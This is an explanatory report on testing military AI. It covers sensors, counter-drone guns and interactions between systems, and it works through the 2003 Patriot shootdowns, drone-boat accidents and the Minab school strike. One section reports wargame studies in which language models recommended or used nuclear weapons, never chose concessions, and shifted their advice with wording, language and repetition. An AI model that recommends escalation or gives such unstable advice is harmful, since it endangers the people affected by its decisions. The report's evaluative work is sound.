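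More data would help, but armed forces often can't get it. Defense One notes that they may have plenty of overhead imagery of a target but very little from other angles. They can't photograph a rival's missiles whenever they like, as self-driving car companies can with pedestrians. Developers increasingly make artificial pictures instead, so errors in those pictures become another condition to test.

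Testing a weapon in only one environment can make its failures in others harder to see. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. The engineers tune it each time it fails there, so it gets better in Europe but may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Testers could catch this by keeping a fixed set of desert and jungle pictures and retesting the weapon on them after every change.

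Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the Pentagon's nine-step scale of technology readiness because a prototype can reach the seventh step with a demonstration in an operational environment, then fail in fog or against camouflage. They suggest that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties where a conventional system needs only a few test conditions.

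The arguments in both papers are plausible, but neither paper measures how much accuracy a fielded weapon loses in unfamiliar conditions. The runway detector made many errors on ordinary pictures, so unfamiliar conditions are only part of the problem.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An enemy will look for the gun's weak points, so testers can treat deception as an eleventh factor, with levels such as none, concealment, decoys and false signals. This adds few tests, since NIST lists 33 for a pairwise array of fifteen factors at four levels, three more than for ten. The array also pairs each kind of deception with snow, dusk and every other level of the other factors at least once, which a separate day of deception tests in good weather would not do.

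For any factor that an enemy can influence, testers should report the worst condition they found as well as the average. Suppose they test an anti-drone gun in 64 equally common conditions. It misses 1 drone in 80 in 63 of them and half the drones in the last. The average miss rate is about 2 per cent, which may satisfy the requirement. But an enemy who discovers the bad condition will attack only in that condition, and the gun will then miss half the drones.

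Real enemies learn, and a mock attacker who follows a fixed script tests only tactics that are already known. The team playing the enemy should therefore see earlier results and use them to choose its next attempt. It should try both to get a drone past an air-defence gun and to provoke the gun into firing at a friendly helicopter, because an enemy can gain as much from the second as from the first.

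### Language models as military advisers

The factors are different for a planning aid built on a language model. Its answers can change with the wording of a question, the order of the options and chance. Chance matters because the software normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers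 shifted when details of the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed a model's decisions.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of its games:

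| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading unless the reader knows that Payne's game included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

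GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, which suggests that deadlines mattered a great deal. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them.

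Changing only the language of a test can change its result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of four languages and three situations. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was winning, it chose to launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

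Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model was to reason, using the situation where Claude's side was already winning:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

This is a designed experiment with two factors, the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning. Reasoning in Japanese lowers the launch rate by about 65 points, averaged over both prompts, and a Japanese prompt lowers it by about 22 points, averaged over both reasoning languages. With the English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, the launch rate was 40 per cent. An instruction to write out the analysis in English, which a tester might have thought harmless, more than doubled that rate (top left corner).

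### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was seeking advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

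All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 84 or 85 times in 100 would produce about the same result, so the figure sounds worse than it is. A more serious inconsistency is that on 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42 per cent.

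The other factors had effects of very different sizes:

- The country mattered most. Across all models, nuclear threats or strikes made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States.
- Sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8 points.
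- Order had a small effect on the escalation questions. With five options, the models chose each position between about 17 and 23 per cent of the time. On arms control questions with two options, however, Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever came second 65 per cent of the time.

A team that tested only for consistency on escalation would have ranked Gemini first, although Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. Its five answers all agreed on 72 per cent of prompts, and 1.9 per cent of its responses recommended nuclear use.

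Five runs are also too few to find advice that a model rarely gives. If a model recommends a strike in 1 run in 20, there is a 77 per cent chance that five runs will include no such recommendation. With thirty runs, as in Touchent's experiment, the chance falls to about 21 per cent.

### What a simulated crisis can show

All three 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2. The model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The measures differ, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and didn't mention civilians. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the model could pick a conventional threat or no escalation without losing a game.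 None of these experiments shows how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Simulated crises are much better at exposing instability. If a model's advice changes when testers repeat a question, translate it or reorder the options, that is a fault whether or not the scenario is realistic. Advice that changes with the country isn't necessarily a fault, because a good adviser might well advise different countries differently. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

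Questions about escalation usually have no agreed right answer. A tester knows whether the gun was pointed at a helicopter, but experts disagree about whether a threat would calm a crisis or escalate it. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers, so their results can't show whether officers would have been more consistent than the models. The fixed options may also have distorted the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of responses, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

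An army would have to test its own planning aid, since instructions, stored documents and model versions all affect the answers. It could begin by varying the wording, option order, language, deadline and supplied documents, with four versions of each. Sixteen prompts can cover every pair of versions from any two of these factors, and running each prompt 30 times gives 480 runs, which a computer can finish in an afternoon. Finding out what officers do with the advice would take longer. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would influence those decisions through the people who read its answers. None of the three 2026 experiments included such people.

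## Outcomes that arise when systems are connected

When an officer follows a planning aid's advice and moves a counter-drone gun to cover a different approach, the officer connects two systems that separate teams tested. Engineers call this a system of systems, a set of separately built and managed systems connected to do a job that none does alone. Each system may have its own signed list of intolerable outcomes, but combining those lists doesn't give a list for the whole.

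An output that is tolerable in one system may trigger an intolerable act in another. Suppose a warning radar near an airfield labels 1 airliner in 100 as a hostile drone. A watchkeeper sees the label on a screen, checks the flight schedule and dismisses the label, so the radar's owners reasonably treat the error as a nuisance. The army then connects the radar to a gun so that the gun's countdown to firing can start earlier. The same wrong label now starts a countdown to firing at an airliner, although nobody has altered the radar and it still meets its requirements.

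Some outcomes arise only from the interaction between systems. If two guns cover the same approach, the software of each may assign an incoming drone to the other gun, so neither fires and the drone reaches the barracks. Neither gun has broken its rules, which allow it to hold fire when another gun is responsible for the target. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) warn in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* that a platform may work on its own and fail at the level of the whole system, and that the problem grows with the number of systems an army integrates. The number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five systems to 45 with ten.

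### Mismatched interfaces

An interface is the agreed form in which one system passes data or commands to another. Two systems can follow the agreed format and still interpret the same data differently. If the warning radar measures bearings from true north, the gun's software treats them as bearings from magnetic north, and the two norths differ by 6 degrees at this airfield, the barrel will point more than 300 metres to one side of a target 3 kilometres away. Similarly, the label "unknown" might mean "not yet examined" to the radar's designers and "examined, and not friendly" to the gun's.

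Two accidents with American drone boats in the summer of 2025 seem to have started at interfaces. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes the earlier one. In June, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that unlocked its autonomy mode. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it sped away with the towboat still attached, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The drone boat then turned and advanced on the towboat's captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a vessel between them, and a third towboat's crew pulled the captain out.

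Keeping 80 metres away from everything is a sensible rule for a boat on the open sea, and releasing the lock by remote control is convenient, but together they were dangerous for a boat on a tow line. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled one from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

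The companies and the Pentagon have said little about who was to blame. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product and that the operator who released the lock in June didn't work for the company. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The public explanation therefore comes from an anonymous source and a book. According to both, people as well as software contributed.

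### Feedback between automated systems

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as input through other systems. The towed boat may have been in a feedback loop. If the tow line was shorter than 80 metres, the boat could never satisfy its rule by speeding up, because it dragged the obstacle behind it.

Suppose the army links several guns so that each warns its neighbours. When one gun's software labels a track hostile, the others lower the confidence they need before they raise an alarm. They then raise more false alarms, which go out as further warnings. If each warning causes r further warnings on average, a single false alarm leads in the end to:

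1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The formula holds when r is below 1. At or above 1, the number of warnings tends to keep growing until something stops it. If each warning causes 0.2 further warnings at each neighbouring gun, a gun with two neighbours gives r = 0.4, and one false alarm becomes 1.7 warnings on average. With four neighbours, r is 0.8 and the average is 5 warnings. With five, r reaches 1. The army could connect four neighbours, find the false alarms tolerable, and then create a runaway alarm by adding one more gun of the same kind. A tester who examined a single gun would measure no feedback.

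### Errors that identical models share

Armies often connect sensors so that one can check another. Suppose two sensors each mislabel an airliner as a hostile drone once in 100 passes, and both must agree before the gun starts a countdown to fire. Multiplying the two rates gives one countdown against an airliner in 10,000 passes, but this is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent.

Statisticians measure how far two errors go together with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the sensors always err together. If each sensor errs with probability p, the probability that both err on the same pass is:

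P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p² is 0.0001 and p × (1 − p) is 0.0099. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00495 = 0.00505, or about once in 198 passes.

| Correlation | Both sensors wrong | With 40 airliners a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 passes | Every 250 days |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,025 | Every 126 days |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | Every 23 days |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | Every 5 days |
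| 1 (identical) | 1 in 100 | Every 2.5 days |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the two sensors' errors nearly doubles the rate at which both are wrong together, compared with independent errors. At 0.5, adding the second sensor only halves the first sensor's error rate. If the errors are identical, the second sensor doesn't reduce the error rate at all and only creates false confidence.

If two copies of one classifier receive nearly the same picture, their errors will have a correlation close to 1. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. Buying the second sensor from another company helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would hope, because both sensors still operate in the same weather.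 Suppose 1 pass in 50 takes place in haze, each sensor is wrong in half of those passes, and neither is ever wrong in clear air. Each is then wrong in 1 pass in 100 overall. If their errors within the haze are independent, both are wrong in a quarter of the hazy passes, which is 1 pass in 200 overall. The weather alone then produces a correlation of 0.49 between their errors.

Testers can't calculate the correlation from separate tests of the two sensors, because each sensor would show 1 error in 100 whatever the correlation. They have to run both sensors on the same passes and count how often both err. In 1,000 joint passes, each sensor should err about 10 times. Independent sensors would probably never err together in that many passes, sensors with a correlation of 0.5 would do so about 5 times, and identical sensors would do so about 10 times. A fairly small trial can reveal a strongly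 correlated pair, but it can't prove that a pair is independent.

Requiring both sensors to agree also means the gun fails to fire at more drones. If each sensor misses 2 drones in 100 and the errors are independent, at least one sensor misses nearly 4 in 100, and the gun does not fire at those drones.

Identical models can also fail together across a fleet. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an extreme case in which an autonomous weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and a fault common to every weapon of its type could lead to mass fratricide, the killing of an army's own troops on a large scale. Correlation doesn't change the average number of wrong shots, but it can concentrate them. Thirty guns with independent errors might produce thirty wrong shots spread over many years, and the army could withdraw the classifier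 after the first. If the errors are identical and a new type of helicopter triggers them, all thirty might come in one afternoon. The list of outcomes to test for across the fleet should therefore include "more than one gun fires at a friendly aircraft on the same day", which no single gun can produce.

A milder drone-boat failure occurred in May 2025, during a Navy exercise off California. More than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril failed, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to Loizos (2025), in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that draws on the same Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and that crews worked through the night to tow them in. The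 Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a sensible response for one faulty boat, but a dozen idle boats are a hazard to every other vessel in the exercise. Even one boat stalling in front of another can cause a collision, as happened in July.

### People with less time or a false picture

The gun's operator has five seconds to veto a shot. If the countdown starts at once but the warning radar's label takes two seconds to cross the network and appear on the screen, the operator has only three seconds to act on it. Scharre measures the damage an autonomous system could do partly by the time between the start of a failure and the moment a person can correct it. By this measure, a slow link makes the same gun more dangerous, because at ten rounds a second it can fire twenty rounds during a two-second delay.

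Connections can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the radar's software is 60 per cent confident that a track is a drone, but the network passes on only the label. The label appears on the screens of the gun operator, the control tower and the commander. When the operator telephones the other two, both confirm that they also have a hostile drone, because all three screens show the same uncertain result from the radar's software.

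In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This concern predates the use of machine learning in weapons. In 2003, human operators controlled Patriot systems that used hand-written classification rules, and they had about a minute to decide.

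### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

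Judged on its own, the Patriot did well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called its missile defence a substantial success and found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties around the same batteries, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000.

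The Tornado is the better-documented case. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British inquiry that found eight contributory factors, spread over several organisations:

| Part of the system | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Patriot software | Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them |
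| Rules of engagement | They let the crew fire in self-defence at anything that met those criteria |
| Crew training | It taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Battery's communications | The equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Battery's identification equipment | Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes |
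| Tornado's transponder | It gave no reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't show |
| Airspace planning | The return route took no account of where the Patriots were |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without a working transponder was misleading |

No single factor explains the deaths of the Tornado's pilot and navigator. They had a procedure for a broken transponder, but they didn't know that theirs was broken. The Patriot crew followed their rules, but if they had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

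American and British accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a military news report, gives US Central Command's findings from the 2004 probe, which attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry accepted the transponder fault but counted it as one of eight factors. The British list is more useful to a tester because some transponder failures are inevitable. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted identification mode's poor performance was no surprise after many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

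The board also criticised the links between the Patriot and other air-defence systems, such as radar aircraft and warships. Planners assumed that the systems shared and matched their tracks, but the systems lacked the necessary links and software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

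### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late October. The account below therefore relies on press reports, mostly with anonymous sources.

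The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database. Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

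Commanders were also using Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into a single view, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts differ on how far AI chose the targets. The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site, and says that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

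Explanations for the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably human. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's account from three sources, who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. By September, the press was describing an unreleased Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review cited old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

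According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson replied that the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If both statements are accurate, nobody was assigned the requirement to check for stale data. The database held what analysts had entered, Maven processed what it received, and each could have passed its own tests. According to the July account, however, warnings existed and people dismissed them. The two accounts may concern different software. The difference matters to testers because a missing check calls for a new requirement, while a warning that everyone dismisses calls for trials with people.

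Speed may have contributed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials as saying that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target against recent imagery took half an hour, checking a thousand would take 42 people working one twelve-hour shift each. But speed is a weak excuse for this strike, because it came on the first day of a planned campaign and staff could have checked the list before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip the optional vetting step for first-day targets. It remains unclear whether Central Command did so.

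### Tracing failures through an activity diagram

An activity diagram shows who does what, in what order, with a separate lane for each person or machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use such diagrams to look for interaction failures while a design is still on paper. Their method has five steps:

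1. Draw the lanes, and divide each lane's work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from a person to a machine or back.
3. Ask a standard set of questions about each marked arrow.
4. Turn the general answers into failures specific to this system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One set of questions concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Another concerns the machine. For the arrow that carries the label and countdown to the gun's operator, it might reveal the following:

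| Question about the output | Possible failure at the gun |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is it acceptable? | Labels are wrong more often for damaged aircraft |
| Bias: do the errors have a pattern? | Most wrong labels concern one type of helicopter |
| Variability: does the same input always give the same output? | The label depends on which tracks came earlier |
| Stability: does a small change in input make a large difference? | The label flickers between "drone" and "aircraft" |
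| Uncertainty: does it show how confident the system is? | Labels at 91 and 99 per cent look the same |
| Robustness: does it get worse gradually near the limits? | The software stays confident in thick fog |

The last step is to consider how these failures affect other systems. Suppose a helicopter hovers near the distance at which the classifier switches labels. The label switches back and forth, the countdown restarts five times in a minute, and the operator either stops paying attention or lets the countdown run. Each switch also sends a warning to the neighbouring guns. Larwood and colleagues point out that a chain of unstable systems can amplify a disturbance, while a well-placed component can damp it. The gun's software could do this by requiring three seconds of steady "aircraft" or "drone" readings before changing the label, but that would leave three seconds less to stop a real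 drone.

The paper illustrates its method with an invented AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It does not measure whether the method finds more problems than other methods do. The method is meant to supplement conventional safety engineering. It focuses on interactions between people and machines, so analysts need another method for loops in which only machines exchange messages.

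### Commands that are unsafe only in combination

STPA, the method of working back from losses to unsafe commands, can cover such loops if analysts extend it to controllers that cooperate. Basic STPA examines one command at a time. The extended version examines combinations, because two commands may each be safe and still cause a loss together. Two guns that share an approach have four combinations when a single drone arrives:

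| | Gun B fires | Gun B holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Gun A fires | Both guns are busy, and a second drone may get through | Safe |
| Gun A holds fire | Safe | The drone gets through |

Analysts then look for reasons the guns might end up in an unsafe cell. Gun A's software may record that gun B is engaging track 14 while gun B's software records that gun A is, or gun A may stop firing two seconds before gun B takes over. The uncrewed aircraft kept abandoning its landing for the same kind of reason, because its software and its remote operator had different information about the wind.

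The number of combinations doubles with each controller, so ten guns have 1,024. Analysts can keep the analysis manageable by first asking whether it would be dangerous for no gun to fire, or for more than one to fire, and naming particular guns only where the answer is yes.

Applied to the Tornado, the method would examine the pilot's command together with the battery's. The pilot followed the correct procedure by descending towards the base. The rules allowed the battery to fire at a descending object that met the criteria for a missile and gave no identification reply, and the combination of the two actions killed two people. An analyst who had drawn both controllers in one diagram could have found this combination without predicting how the transponder would fail.

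### Testing the connected systems

Integration testing checks whether systems work together after each has passed its own tests. Assaad and Hepworth want tests at both levels, with a mixture of simulated and real trials. For the gun and its new neighbours, a team could add one complication at a time:

1. Send every type of message across each link, and check that both ends give it the same meaning.
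2. Connect the systems in pairs, then all together, with unloaded guns and simulated tracks.
3. Delay, repeat, corrupt and cut the messages, and record what each system does without them.
4. Run realistic traffic for days, so that feedback and clock errors have time to build up.
5. Repeat the most worrying cases with real aircraft and no ammunition.

The third step would have covered the case of the Patriot battery that was deployed to war without its communications equipment. A system of systems that depends on every link for safety needs a safe way to operate when a link is missing or fails.

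Realistic traffic matters because the ratio of friendly flights to missiles affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose air-defence software wrongly flags 1 friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile and detects every real missile. With Iraq's 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 per cent of the alarms would be false. In an exercise with 90 friendly flights and 90 missiles, the crew would probably see no false alarms and would learn to trust every alarm.

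Testers should also plant errors in targeting networks. They could insert fifty outdated records into a copy of the target database, place the corrections in the other tools that analysts use, and count how many of the fifty reach a commander with no warning. This test would have shown whether stale data was caught, without testers having to decide whether the target software or the people were responsible for catching it.

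### Do operators catch the errors?

Designers often rely on a person to correct the machine. In the conference summary *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say that testers don't effectively check this assumption and often leave out the possibility that a person will overrule a machine that was right. They argue that the person is a component of the system and that tests must measure the person and the machine together.

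They give the example of an AI that is 95 per cent reliable, but whose errors people struggle to correct, and which may do worse in practice than one that is 90 per cent reliable with a better partnership. Some invented figures for 1,000 decisions show how this could happen, and how easily a tester could draw the wrong conclusion:

| | AI that is 95% reliable | AI that is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
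| Errors by the AI | 50 | 100 |
| Errors that operators correct | 10 | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 20 |
| Correct decisions that operators overturn | 0 | 27 |
| Final errors | 40 | 47 |

The first AI is slightly better when overturned decisions are counted along with corrected errors. A team that counted only corrected errors would choose the second. For the gun, an overturned decision is a veto that stops it from shooting down an attacking drone.

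Testers can run a classifier on a million pictures, but trials with people are small. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems, and see no validated way to simulate human operators instead. The gun's safety calculation used a 1 in 10 chance that the operator fails to stop a wrong shot. If twenty operators each faced two wrong shots and four of the forty got through, the result would match that figure exactly, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent.

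The wrong shots should also be rare and unannounced, because an operator who expects ten in an hour will watch more closely than one who has sat through six quiet weeks. Testers could hide two in an eight-hour night shift, with normal traffic, other duties and real network delays. Asking a colleague makes things worse when several screens repeat the same false label, so testers should include such cases too.

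### Who owns the list for the whole

The owner needs authority over every connected system and over the connections, which rules out a programme manager, who has authority over one system at most. In the Tornado case, the air operations centre coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander held operational command of the Patriot units. Only the combined headquarters in Qatar had authority over both. That headquarters, or a deputy with the power to move a return route and order batteries to hold fire, would have had to sign a list for Patriots and returning aircraft.

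The airfield commander can be responsible for the list while the gun works only with the control tower and a local radar. Once the army connects the gun to a regional network, the regional air-defence commander should take over the list. An acquisition official of similar rank should also sign it, because a commander can order a gun to stop firing but usually can't order a redesign. For the strike planning in Iran, Central Command was probably the lowest authority that could have required a check for stale data, regardless of who built the check.

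A senior owner may be too far from the details to notice that two connected systems define north differently. Each programme should therefore supply a short statement of what its outputs mean, how often they are wrong, which data and models it shares with other systems, and what it assumes those systems will do. A standing integration team can compare the statements and draft the list. Assaad and Hepworth also want clear responsibilities and records of key decisions at every stage, which would help investigators afterwards.

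Some changes should reopen the list even if every component stays the same:

| Change | Why the old list may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A label that went to a person now triggers a machine | A nuisance becomes a wrong shot |
| Two systems begin to use the same model or data | Their agreement is weaker evidence |
| A person's step disappears or gets shorter | Errors that the person caught now pass through |
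| Traffic increases or changes | Rare combinations become common |
| A link fails, and the parts work alone | Each part lacks information that its designers assumed |

The list should also be reviewed when a component is retrained. Boardman, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, expects testing to be repeated, perhaps quickly and in the theatre of war, whenever the context of use changes.

A new link doesn't have to restart the whole process. If it did, commanders could object that they'd never connect anything. An eleventh system adds at most ten pairs to the 45 among the first ten systems, and the team can begin with those new pairs and the chains of commands that run through them. A connection that only stores data nobody acts on needs little more than a note. Under fire, the owner may reasonably accept a link after one day's testing, but should write down which outcomes nobody has checked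 and switch the link off if the emergency ends before those outcomes are checked.

Adding a safeguard also adds a connection between systems. After the strike on Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the new AI check reads the same outdated database as the targeting software, both will misidentify a school as a naval base, and their errors will have a correlation close to 1. A check against current satellite images or public maps would at least produce different errors.

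## How much evidence is enough to field a system

Before fielding the counter-drone gun, an official needs to know how often it will try to shoot at a crewed aircraft. The army's limit for the gun's software is 1 wrong fire command in 30,000 passes. Suppose testers have watched 1,000 passes and seen no wrong command. That is too few passes to show that the software meets the limit, because software that errs once in 3,000 passes, ten times the allowed rate, would have about a 72 per cent chance of making no errors in 1,000 passes.

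### Counting trials without a failure

Testers can calculate how many failure-free trials they would need to conclude, with confidence C, that a system's failure rate is no higher than p. Here p is the highest failure rate that the authority will accept, and C is the confidence it wants.

1. A gun that fails at exactly the rate p gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
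3. The testers want so bad a gun to pass only rarely, so they set this probability equal to 1 − C.
4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C), and therefore:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence and a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, which testers round up to 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time at 40 passes a day |
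|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 days |
| 1 in 30,000 | 89,871 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 205 years |
| 1 in 290 million | About 869 million | 59,500 years |

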